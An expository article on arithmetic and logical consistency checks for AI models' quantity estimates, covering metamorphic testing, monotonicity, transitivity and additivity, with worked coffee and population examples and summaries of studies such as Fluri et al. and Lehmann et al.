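# Arithmetic and logical consistency checks on AI systems' quantity estimates

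## What a consistency check on a number is

A consistency check tests numerical estimates without requiring the tester to know the right answer. The tester asks for several quantities that have a known relation and checks whether the answers satisfy it. For example, a country's daily coffee consumption multiplied by 365 must equal its annual consumption, and the coffee people drink at home cannot exceed the total they drink. If an AI system's answers break such a relation by more than a stated tolerance, this counts as a violation, and at least one of the answers must be wrong.

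The method applies to quantity estimates, meaning numbers a language model gives for real-world quantities without looking them up or finding them in its prompt. Most of the relations used are of a few kinds: order (the larger thing should get the larger number), addition of parts to a whole, ratios and unit conversions, and agreement between a direct estimate and one the model builds from components. The idea comes from software testing in the 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to language models, including in a 2023 proposal for evaluating models that outperform the people who judge them.

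### Estimates without an answer key

The usual way to test an estimate is to compare it with the correct value, called ground truth. For many of the estimates people want from AI systems, ground truth isn't available. The value may lie in the future, or measuring it may cost far more than the answer is worth. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents about a thousand real-world Fermi problems, which are questions whose answers people can only approximate because precise measurement is impossible or impractical. The title, which refers to a computational linguistics conference, is an example.

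The numbers in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) matter more. The company had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would take without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Anthropic extrapolated from such figures to the productivity of American labour. But nobody observed how long the people in those conversations would have needed without AI, because they did use it.

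Software testers have long had this difficulty. They call a way to tell whether a program's output is correct a test oracle, and they call the lack of a usable one the oracle problem. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a program that computes sines. If the program returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12, few people can tell by looking whether that is right. But the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x, so a tester can run the program again on π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ, the program has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value of either sine.

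Chen, Cheung and Yiu named the technique in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y, in a network whose links have lengths. In all but small networks, it is hard to confirm that the returned path is the shortest. A tester can, however, run the program from y to x, and the distance must be the same. Or the tester can pick a point v along the returned path and ask for the distances from x to v and from v to y, which must sum to the original distance. Chen and colleagues put an error into such a program and showed on a small network that these reruns expose it. The faulty program failed to keep the smaller of two values when it updated its running distances. The two reruns are closely analogous to two ways of testing estimates, which are asking for one quantity in two ways and asking for the parts of a whole.

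The relation can also be an inequality. Segura and colleagues also give the example that adding a keyword to a search query should never increase the number of results. Their Google search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation in general as a necessary condition on two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), meaning that any correct f satisfies it. A violation therefore indicates a fault even when no one can judge the individual outputs.

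A failed check proves an error only if the relation is necessary, meaning that correct answers must satisfy it. The reversed-path check is sound when every street is two-way, but if some are one-way, the two distances can differ even though the program is correct. This mistake is easy to make with language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open-weight models, using relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same label". On average, 18% of tests failed. They reviewed 937 of the violations by hand and judged only around 60% to be real faults. Most of the others came from flaws in the test itself, such as an automatic paraphrase that changed the meaning, so that a different label could be correct.

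Relations between quantities are more reliable than those in the text tasks because they come from arithmetic. For example, a year has 365 days regardless of the model's answers. But the wording of the questions can still cause some of the same problem. "Coffee drunk in the country" includes what tourists drink, while "coffee per resident" arguably does not. The tester has to make sure that the questions concern the same quantity before attributing a mismatch to the model.

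### Coffee in a country of 60 million

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester asks a model four questions about coffee consumption in a country of 60 million people, each in a new session with no access to the others. The model answers that the country drinks 12 billion litres a year; that it drinks 25 million litres a day; that people drink 8 billion litres a year at home and 6 billion elsewhere; and that the average inhabitant drinks half a litre a day. Each answer implies an annual total.

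| What the tester asked for | Answer | Arithmetic | Implied annual total (litres) | Log₁₀ of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual consumption | 12 billion litres | none | 12 billion | 10.08 |
| Daily consumption | 25 million litres | × 365 | 9.1 billion | 9.96 |
| Annual consumption at home and elsewhere | 8 billion and 6 billion litres | 8 + 6 | 14 billion | 10.15 |
| Daily consumption per person | 0.5 litres | × 60 million × 365 | 11 billion | 10.04 |

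The country has only one annual total, so at most one of these four answers can be exactly right. No single answer looks absurd, and the disagreement shows up only after the tester converts all of them to the same quantity.

The last column gives gaps in orders of magnitude because estimates of this kind tend to be wrong by a factor. Someone who does not know how much coffee a country drinks could easily be off by a factor of two or ten in either direction, and it makes sense to treat double the true figure and half of it as equally bad answers. Subtraction does not treat them equally. If the truth is 12 billion, an answer of 24 billion is off by 12 billion, while an answer of 6 billion is off by only 6 billion. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both are off by 0.30. One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and the gap between two answers that should be equal is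 the difference between their logarithms. The largest gap in the table, between the total from the daily figure and the sum of the two parts, is 0.19, or a factor of about 1.5.

Kalyan and colleagues score accuracy on the same scale, following the practice of Fermi contests at science olympiads. An answer A′ to a question with reference answer A earns

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ · |log₁₀(A′/A)|)

so an exact answer gets 1, each order of magnitude costs a third of a point, and anything three or more orders out gets nothing. If the true total in the coffee country were 11 billion litres, the 14 billion would still score 0.97. By the standards of a Fermi contest the model has done well on all four questions, and the inconsistency is minor. By the standards of a coffee importer it may not be.

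The check needs a tolerance because part of the mismatch may be rounding. "Half a litre" could mean anything from 0.45 to 0.55 litres, which puts the implied total between 9.9 and 12.0 billion litres, and the top of that range just reaches the model's direct answer. Rounding doesn't explain the daily figure so easily, since even 27.5 million litres a day comes to only 10 billion a year. With a tolerance of 10%, one of the six possible pairs of totals passes (the direct answer and the per-person answer) and the other five are violations. With a tolerance of half an order of magnitude, all six pass.

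The tester also used separate sessions, which makes the test stricter. If all four questions had been in one prompt (joint elicitation), the model could have settled on 12 billion litres a year, divided by 365, and reported 33 million litres a day. The two answers would then agree because the model can divide, and the second would not be an independent estimate. With separate elicitation, the model has to produce each number without seeing the others, so any agreement has to come from what it has learned about coffee and countries. Joint elicitation can also change the estimates themselves, which is another reason to distinguish the two procedures when reading results.

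### What a gap proves

The sense in which a violation shows that something is wrong can be made exact. Let t be the logarithm of the true value, and let a and b be the logarithms of two answers that ought to be equal. The errors are |a − t| and |b − t|, and the gap is g = |a − b|. Going from a to b by way of t can never be shorter than going directly, so

g = |a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |t − b|.

The two errors therefore sum to at least g. At least one answer must be off by g/2 or more, because two errors smaller than g/2 would sum to less than g. This holds whatever the value of t, as long as t exists.

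For the coffee country, the widest gap is 0.19, and half of it corresponds to a factor of about 1.24. At least one of the two estimates, 9.1 billion and 14 billion, must be off by at least that factor. The larger error is smallest if the true total is about 11.3 billion, the geometric mean, which would make the daily figure too low and the two-part figure too high by equal factors. If the true total is anything else, at least one of the estimates is further off, but the check does not show which one.

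This is a lower bound on the error, and the real error may be much larger. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) derives a similar guarantee for classifiers, systems that choose among fixed labels, and includes an example that shows how loose such a bound can be. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of human researchers, compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and marked each pair as a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. Using only the number of times each grader gave each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel calculates that at least one grader was at most about 45% accurate on at least one of the three verdicts, whatever the correct answers were. Measured against the judgments of human experts, GPT-4 was in fact about 14% accurate on ties.

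A gap of zero does not guarantee accuracy. If g is zero, a equals b, but both can be any distance from t. Multiplying every answer in the coffee example by ten gives 120 billion litres a year, 250 million a day, 80 and 60 billion for the two parts, and five litres per person per day. All the logarithms rise by exactly 1, so the gaps stay the same. A reader would balk at five litres a day, but only from outside knowledge of how much people drink, not from comparing the four answers. Consistency checks cannot detect a shared error, which is an error that every answer has in common. It is therefore useful to call a set of answers coherent only in the sense that they could all be true together.

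Corrada-Emmanuel notes that if two experts disagree on a test, they cannot both be entirely correct, but if they agree completely, every evaluation of them remains possible, including that both got everything wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares such checks to error-correcting codes, which catch some corrupted bits and miss others. Chen and colleagues had already noted that when one program checks another, any output the checker rejects is incorrect, but an output it accepts may be incorrect too. Agreement might still be some evidence of correctness, depending on how often a model's errors occur together, which is an empirical question that the algebra does not settle.

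### Accuracy, calibration and repeatability

Accuracy is closeness to ground truth. In the multiplied-by-ten example, accuracy falls sharply while consistency is unchanged. Two other properties are also easy to confuse with consistency.

Calibration concerns stated confidence. A model is calibrated if the intervals it calls 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this on Fermi questions from Science Olympiad contests, using small commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Intervals that the models gave as 99% certain contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped: GPT-4o-mini's intervals caught the truth 63% of the time at a stated 90%, and 64% at a stated 99%. (These are old models by now, and the figures say little about current ones.)

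Epstein and colleagues tried a remedy that can improve a model's calibration without making its estimates consistent. They took questions with known answers, measured how far the truth fell outside the model's intervals, and widened all new intervals by a margin based on those misses. Coverage rose to about the stated level. But the procedure moves both ends of an interval outward by the same amount, so the midpoint stays where it was. If it were applied to the coffee country, the model might become perfectly calibrated while the midpoints of its intervals still implied 9.1 billion litres by one route and 14 billion by another. Unlike a consistency check, calibration also requires known answers for at least a sample of questions.

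Repeatability means getting the same answer to the same question. Language models often lack it because they generate text by sampling from probabilities. Zheng and colleagues note that identical prompts can produce different responses even at settings meant to remove this randomness, because of details of software and hardware. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4's probability judgments lacked both consistency and repeatability. The probability of an event and the probability of its not happening must sum to 1, and GPT-4's judgments systematically departed from identities of this kind. Its answers also varied when the experimenters asked about the same event repeatedly, most widely for events to which it gave middling probabilities on average.

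A model can be repeatable or consistent without being both. One that always answers "12 billion litres a year" and always answers "25 million litres a day" is repeatable but contradicts itself every time. Another model's annual and daily figures might both vary between sessions, but have averages that match. A violation found by asking each question once is therefore hard to interpret. If answers to the plain annual question ranged from 9 to 14 billion litres across repeated sessions, the widest gap in the table of coffee figures would be no larger than the spread of answers to that one question.

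## Order: monotonic answers and pairwise comparisons

The relations in the coffee example were equalities. Order relations are weaker checks, because they require only that the larger quantity get the larger estimate, by any margin. But the tester needs to know very little about the quantities to use them, often just that one includes the other or comes later.

### Three order checks

In a monotonicity check, the tester asks one question at several points along a scale, such as a series of dates. Let t(s) be the logarithm of the true value at point s, and a(s) the logarithm of the model's answer. If t(s) can never fall as s rises, consistent answers must satisfy a(s₁) ≤ a(s₂) whenever s₁ < s₂. For example, the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2030 cannot exceed the number by 2035, so forecasts of 12,000 for 2030 and 11,000 for 2035 are inconsistent.

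The lower bound on error for equalities carries over. If the answers fall by d = a(s₁) − a(s₂), then

d = [a(s₁) − t(s₁)] + [t(s₁) − t(s₂)] + [t(s₂) − a(s₂)] ≤ |a(s₁) − t(s₁)| + |a(s₂) − t(s₂)|

because the middle bracket is zero or negative. At least one of the two answers must therefore be off by d/2 or more. For the Everest forecasts that is a factor of only about 1.04, so this particular contradiction is real but small.

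Another check compares a choice with two numbers. The tester asks which of two rivers is longer and, in separate sessions, asks for the length of each. If the model picks the Danube but gives the Rhine the larger figure, at least one of the three answers is wrong. (Both figures should be in the same unit, since otherwise the test also involves conversion.)

A transitivity check uses only the model's choices. A model that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. If it ranks C above A, its choices form a cycle. The shortest cycle has two members. For example, a model comparing the Danube and the Rhine might pick whichever river the question names first. A model that answered every comparison from one fixed set of numbers would always pass, because numbers cannot form a cycle.

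Whether a quantity can fall depends on the exact wording of the question. The total number of medicines a regulator has approved cannot be lower by 2035 than by 2030, but the regulator can approve fewer during 2035 than during 2030. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest can only grow, but the number of them still alive can shrink. Sports records normally move one way, with times falling in the 100 metres and distances rising in the long jump, but a federation can strike out a record for doping and leave a worse one in its place. Cumulative counts also need a fixed starting date, because without one a model may count from today in one session and from the beginning of records in another.

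### Forecasts at successive dates

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the monotonicity check to forecasts, where ground truth doesn't exist yet. They wrote 50 questions, partly with GPT-4's help, and asked each for the years 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions concerned sports records, how many people will have accomplished some feat, and how many times some event will have occurred. To reduce random variation, they ran each query several times and took the median forecast.

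They scored each set of five forecasts as

violation = (1 − ρ)/2

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the forecasts and the years. It is 1 if the two have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and forecasts in random order would average 0.5. (For a record that can only fall, the required order is the reverse.) Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. The following invented forecasts of the number of people who will have climbed Everest show how the score behaves.

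| Forecasts for the five years (thousands) | ρ | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 7, 9, 8, 10, 11 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 7, 80, 8, 90, 100 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score depends only on the order of the forecasts. In the third row, the forecast falls by a factor of ten between 2028 and 2032, so at least one of those two numbers is off by a factor of three or more. Yet the score is the same as for the mild dip in the second row. The fourth row contains no violation but still scores 0.15, because ties lower the correlation. But ties alone never push a rising series above 0.2, so the count of strong violations is more reliable than the average score.

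GPT-3.5-turbo produced strong violations on 42% of the 50 questions, with an average score of 0.23. GPT-4 produced them on 16%, or 8 questions, with an average score of 0.11. Some of the violations might come from the wording. One question was how many new medicines the US drug regulator will approve "by the year X", which a model could read as a yearly rate.

These results are mainly of historical interest, since both models are several generations old. The next experiments use newer models and test order through comparisons between things rather than forecasts at successive dates.

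### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' pairwise choices matched their own numerical estimates. They tested ten open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), which is small by commercial standards. The paper appeared first as a preprint and then, in March 2026, in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference.

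The questions covered ten attributes: atomic numbers of elements, heights of buildings and mountains, populations of cities and countries, lengths of rivers, capacities of stadiums, university enrolments, social media followings and the heat of chilli peppers. Most attributes had about 1,000 entities. Lehmann and colleagues paired each entity with one from the upper half of the range and one from the lower half, so that the set contained both close and easy comparisons.

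Each pair went into twelve prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, and each wording appeared with the names in both orders. Other prompts asked for the number belonging to each entity in three wordings, and Lehmann and colleagues kept the answer in which the model had the most confidence. They then computed three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy, p, is the share of choices that are correct.
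- Internal consistency, c, is the share of choices that agree with the order of the model's own two numbers.
- Numerical accuracy, n, is the share of comparisons in which the model's own two numbers are in the correct order.

Only internal consistency is a consistency check. The other two require ground truth.

Numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better by comparing their own two numerical estimates and picking the larger. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy didn't always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than much larger models, but their pairwise accuracy was still low.

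The three measures are connected by simple arithmetic. When a choice agrees with the numbers, both are right or both are wrong. When they disagree, exactly one is right, because there are only two possible answers. The difference n − p is therefore the share of cases in which only the numbers are right minus the share in which only the choice is right, and those two shares sum to 1 − c. It follows that

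|n − p| ≤ 1 − c

so a large difference in accuracy is possible only if the model often contradicts itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that n is 85%, p is 70% and c is 75%. The model contradicts itself in 25% of cases, and the numbers are right in 20% and the choice in 5%. The consistency check alone cannot show which to believe. But since n exceeded p for these models, the numbers were the better bet when the two disagreed.

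A model's pairwise choice can be correct even when it contradicts the model's own numerical estimates. When Lehmann and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for heights, it estimated 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for the Grand Colombier. When they asked which was lower and let it reason first, it chose Mount Davis. That choice was correct, because Mount Davis is 979 metres high and the Grand Colombier is 1,534.

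Some details of the method favour the numerical answers over the comparisons. The numerical measure uses the most confident of three answers, while the pairwise measure counts all twelve. If a reply contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth, to avoid mistaking a year for a population. For cities, the number prompts asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison prompts asked only for the city's population, so a model could answer both correctly and still appear inconsistent. These details probably widen the difference between the two accuracies, but they cannot explain why a model's choice changes when the two names are swapped.

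### Name order, fame and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might drive the choices: the order of the names in the prompt, the entity's popularity (measured by page views), and co-occurrence. Co-occurrence means how closely the entity's name is associated in text with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest".

These cues often point to the right answer. The more popular of two countries had the larger population in 68% of pairs, so a model that simply picks famous countries can score well without comparing populations. Among chemical elements, the same cue was right only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the famous ones. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced subset. They labelled each comparison by whether each cue pointed to the correct answer and whether the model's own numbers did, then sampled equally from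 the resulting 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In this subset, no cue is right more than half the time, and no cue is correlated with another. Balancing the data meant discarding most of it. For countries, they kept about 80 to 290 of some 4,700 comparisons per model.

They measured each cue's effect with a risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect.

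Name order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it favoured. The ratios were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models, but in most of the smaller ones name order mattered more than the numbers. The ratios depend on a model's baseline accuracy, so comparing them within a model is safer than comparing them between models.

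Lehmann and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model that predicts a language model's choices from the three cues alone. Averaged across attributes, it predicted between 59% and 70% of choices correctly, depending on the language model. For the smallest language models, it was more accurate than predictions based on their own numerical estimates. It correctly predicted 81% of OLMo2-7B's choices between countries.

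Larger models used the cues more selectively. They tended to follow their numbers when the two numbers were far apart and changed little with rewording, and to rely on cues when the numbers were close together or changed with rewording. The 1-billion-parameter models hardly made this distinction. This explains how a large model can choose better than a small one whose numbers rank the entities just as well.

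Reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before answering raised the three Qwen3 models' pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and their internal consistency by nearly as much. These gains were smaller than one might expect, because consistency should have approached 100% if the models had recalled both numbers and then compared them. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that the model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In other cases, the numbers differed from those it gave to direct questions. When comparing the two mountains, Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that Mount Davis was about 1,482 metres high, almost 700 metres less than its direct answer.

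### How the cues arise in training

The preference for famous names and favoured positions appears to come from the order in which models learn. In the preprint *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 163 million parameters and saved copies throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then predicted each copy's choices from three factors: how often the training text had mentioned each entity so far, the position of the names, and the true values. They judged that a factor mattered at that stage if removing it made the predictions worse.

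The answers depended first on how often each item appeared in the training text, then on position, and last on true values. In the early stage, for example, a model that goes by frequency ranks France as larger than Brazil because the training text mentions France about three times as often, even though Brazil has about 15 times the area.

Chan and colleagues then changed the training text. When it contained no worked comparisons, or only 0.01%, the small models never got beyond the position phase. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they skipped the position phase and went from frequency to true values. When the text mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. Because the researchers controlled the text, these results are evidence that the text causes the phases, at least in very small models.

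They could only observe larger models, so they examined saved copies of OLMo-2, a family whose developers publish both the training data and the intermediate versions. On country areas, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters stayed in the position phase throughout. The 13-billion model began to follow true values after about 1 trillion tokens of text, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The earliest available copy of the largest model followed frequency in 15 of 18 variants of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller entity, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer.

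The two sets of experiments fit together well. OLMo2-7B, which stayed with position throughout pretraining, is also a model whose finished version Lehmann and colleagues found especially easy to sway by swapping the names. A contradiction between a choice and two numbers can therefore come from the way the model makes comparisons. (Whether some contradictions also show that the model has no settled estimate is a separate question.)

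### Cycles in dates and places

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested transitivity on twelve models, including larger ones such as GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They asked the models to compare every pair of items within a set. For sets of 20 dated items, they asked which item came earlier. For a set of 20 US cities and a set of US states, they asked which place lay further east and which lay further north. They drew each answer as an arrow from one item to the other. If the answers are consistent, the items can be arranged in a line with every arrow pointing forward.

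Their score is the number of arrows that point backward after an algorithm has put the items in a good order, divided by the largest number that could be unavoidable, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N items. A model that answered "before" to every question, with each pair presented in both orders, would score 100%. The scores are upper bounds because the algorithm only approximates the best order, which is computationally too hard to find in general. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

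| Model | Dates: art | Dates: ancient | Dates: recent | States: east–west | States: north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

The strongest models of that time were nearly free of cycles on geography but not on dates. With 20 items, there can be at most 190 backward arrows, so o4-mini's 14.7% is 28 arrows.

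Qwen3-235B's scores may be misleading. In another test, Lin and colleagues put the coordinates of 20 fictional places in the prompt, so the models needed no knowledge of geography. GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0%, while Qwen3-235B scored 63% on one axis and 73% on the other. Something about the prompts or the answer format may have caused its errors.

Llama-3-8B did far worse on east and west than on north and south. Several models showed this pattern, which Lin and colleagues attribute to mistakes in comparing negative numbers such as −82 and −91, since US longitudes are usually written as negative. These mistakes affect the score only because the models made them inconsistently. A model that made the mistake every time would have reversed east and west throughout and produced no cycles.

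### Order without scale

Lin and colleagues also used the order of the states on each axis to draw the map that each model's answers implied. GPT-4o's map roughly resembled the real one. But such a map shows only which state lies further east or north, not whether two neighbours are 50 or 500 kilometres apart.

Psychologists make the same distinction for human estimates. In *Metrics and Mappings*, Brown and Siegler (1993) separate metric knowledge, or how the values in a domain are distributed, from mapping knowledge, or how the items rank relative to each other. Someone may know that Spain has more people than Portugal without knowing whether such countries have one million inhabitants or a hundred million.

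The size of the errors and the accuracy of the ranking can change independently, as Brown and Siegler (1991) showed in *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*. They asked 24 students to estimate the populations of 99 countries, taught them the true figures for 24 of these, and then had them estimate all 99 again. For the other 75 countries, the typical error fell by 48%, from 20.9 million to 10.9 million, but the rank correlation between estimates and true populations rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. The students had learned roughly how many people countries tend to have, but very little about which countries have more.

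In a second experiment, Brown and Siegler chose facts to mislead students. Students tended to overestimate European populations and underestimate Asian ones, and one group saw only facts about large European and small Asian countries, which fitted this belief. Their ranking of other countries in those two regions got worse, but their typical error still fell from 35.6 million to 24.0 million. The students also judged better-known countries to be more populous, much as Lehmann and colleagues' models favoured popular entities.

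Turning a rank into a number may be a separate skill. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) found in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* that people who were better at marking numbers on a blank line also estimated country populations slightly more accurately.

Order checks concern only mapping knowledge. Suppose a model gave each country's population as its rank, with 1 for the smallest, 2 for the next and so on. Its numbers would agree with its choices and no cycle would appear, but every answer would be absurd as a population. More generally, replacing each answer x with f(x) doesn't change the result of any order check if f always gives a larger output for a larger input. Examples are multiplying by ten and squaring positive numbers. Passing the checks also doesn't show that the order is right, as the mirror-image map illustrates.

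The same limit applies to what Lehmann and colleagues call numerical accuracy, even though it uses ground truth. It measures only whether two numbers are in the right order, so a model whose river lengths were all ten times too long would get a perfect score. Lehmann and colleagues measured distance from the true values separately. Larger models tended to be somewhat closer, but even the largest made significant errors. Mistral-7B's good numerical accuracy therefore shows that it ranks entities well, but not that it knows their sizes.

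Knowing the order of quantities can help limit their size once one true value is available. Brown and Siegler give the example of someone who doesn't know the population of Malaysia but remembers that Japan has about 120 million people and believes that Malaysia has fewer. Any estimate above 120 million would contradict that belief. A tester can apply the same check to a model by placing a few known quantities among the unknown ones. Each known quantity gives only a one-sided limit, however, so an estimate of 12,000 people for Malaysia would pass.

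## Parts and wholes: whether estimates add up

Order checks miss any distortion that leaves the ranking unchanged, but checking whether the parts add up to the whole catches most of these distortions. Suppose a model's population estimates, in millions, are the squares of the true figures. It would put two regions of 3 and 4 million people at 9 and 16 million, and the country they make up, which has 7 million, at 49 million. The estimates are in the right order, but the two regions add up to 25 million instead of 49 million.

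An additivity check compares a model's estimate of a whole with its estimates of the parts. If the true values satisfy t₁ + … + tₙ = t, the estimates of the parts, b₁ to bₙ, must add up to the estimate of the whole, a. A model that distorts all positive quantities by the same increasing rule will always pass only if the rule is multiplication by a constant. Additivity is therefore a much stricter test than a check on order, although a model whose answers are all ten times too large still passes. It also requires more care from the tester, who has to choose parts that together make up the whole and ask for a kind of estimate that can be added.

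### When parts must sum to the whole

The parts must not overlap, they must together cover the whole, and the questions about them must use the same definition as the question about the whole. If any of these conditions isn't met, even correct answers will fail the check.

Overlap between parts makes their sum too large. Adding central and local government spending, for example, counts grants to local authorities twice, once when central government pays them and again when the local authorities spend them. The numbers of people who speak each of a country's languages can add up to more than its population, because some people speak two.

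A missing category makes the sum of the parts too small. If a test divides a household budget into rent, food, transport and clothing, it leaves out insurance and dentists, so a model would fail the check even if all its estimates were correct. The tester can add a question about "everything else", or split the whole into two parts that together cover it, such as coffee drunk at home and coffee drunk elsewhere.

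If the definition changes between the whole and its parts, the sum of the parts can come out too high or too low. If the tester asks how much coffee a country drinks and then how much its households buy, the second figure includes coffee they pour away. Mismatched dates can cause the same error, as when a model gives a country's current population but its regions' populations at the last census.

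Some figures can't be summed. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) discusses unemployment as an example. The numbers of unemployed people in each region add up to the national number, but regional unemployment rates don't add up to the national rate, which is the total number of unemployed people divided by the total labour force.

A tester who can't meet every condition may still be able to check the estimates in one direction. The sum of the parts can't exceed the whole if none of them overlap, even if the list is incomplete, and it can't be less than the whole if the parts cover everything, even if some overlap.

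### What a mismatch proves

The lower bound on error from the coffee example also applies to sums of positive quantities. If the parts sum to k times the whole, at least one of the answers is off by a factor of √k or more. If every answer were within a smaller factor of the truth, the sum of the parts would be too, and it would differ from the estimated whole by a factor of less than k. For the country in the coffee example, the model gave 8 and 6 billion litres for the parts and 12 billion for the whole, a ratio of 1.17, so at least one of the three answers is off by a factor of at least 1.08.

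Checking whether the parts add up to the whole is poor at detecting errors in small parts. If the true parts are 1,000, 10 and 1, a model that answers 10 for the last one is wrong by an order of magnitude, but the sum rises only from 1,011 to 1,020. Errors in the parts can also cancel out. Answers of 13 billion litres at home and 1 billion elsewhere give the same total as 8 billion and 6 billion.

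Hu and Kang point out that in a table with 76 regions, eight states and a national total, addition determines only nine of the 85 figures, and the 76 regional ones can be anything. In another of their examples, two stores expect to sell 40 and 60 units, but management wants the figures to sum to 85. Six procedures for meeting that total all pass an additivity check, but they give the first store anything from 27.5 to 51.1 units. If the stores used these figures to allocate stock, the worst of the six would have an expected cost 61% higher than the best.

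### Means add, but medians usually don't

Even when the parts are well chosen, a perfectly consistent estimator can fail the check because of the kind of number it reports. Someone who is unsure of a quantity can describe it with a probability distribution, which a single estimate then summarises. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the true quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The median is a quantile, as is the 95th percentile, which the true quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding.

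Means always add, whether or not the parts are related to each other. Medians and other quantiles generally don't.

Take two independent parts with lognormal distributions, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. This is a natural description of a quantity known only to within some factor. Let each part have a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, which gives it about a two-thirds chance of lying between 37 and 272. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the median, to

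100 × e^(1/2) ≈ 165

so the whole has a mean of 330. The usual way to approximate the median of the whole is to treat the sum as another lognormal with the same mean and variance. The square of its log standard deviation is then ln(1 + (e − 1)/2) ≈ 0.62, and its median is

330 × e^(−0.62/2) ≈ 240.

| Summary reported | Each part | Sum of the two parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 200 | about 240 |
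| Mean | 165 | 330 | 330 |
| 95th percentile | 520 | 1,040 | under 900 |

An estimator that reported the correct median of all three distributions would answer 100 for each part and 240 for the whole. Its answers would look inconsistent by a factor of 1.2, though each is correct. The gap grows with the number of parts. With ten such parts, the medians sum to 1,000, while the median of the whole is about 1,500. That is a gap of 0.18 orders of magnitude, almost as large as the widest one in the coffee example.

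The sum of the parts' 95th percentiles errs in the other direction, because two independent parts are unlikely to be that high at the same time. Hu and Kang measured this effect in quarterly figures for overnight trips within Australia from 1998 to 2017. They made 28 forecasts, each for one quarter ahead, using bell-curve distributions for all regions, states and the country. They then calculated the national 95th percentile in two ways, by adding up the regions' 95th percentiles and by taking the 95th percentile of the regions' total.

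The first method always gave a higher figure, by 3.2 to 3.3 million trips. The typical difference was 159.9% of the width of the national forecast's 90% interval, and for the states it was 64%. Both figures came from the same forecast, but they differed because the regions' uncertainties partly cancel in the total. With 100 independent regions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviations sum to 100, but the standard deviation of the total is 10.

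This is one data set, and Hu and Kang don't claim that gaps of this size are common. It also doesn't show how medians behave for skewed quantities. The tourism forecasts were bell curves, which have the same mean and median, so their medians added up exactly.

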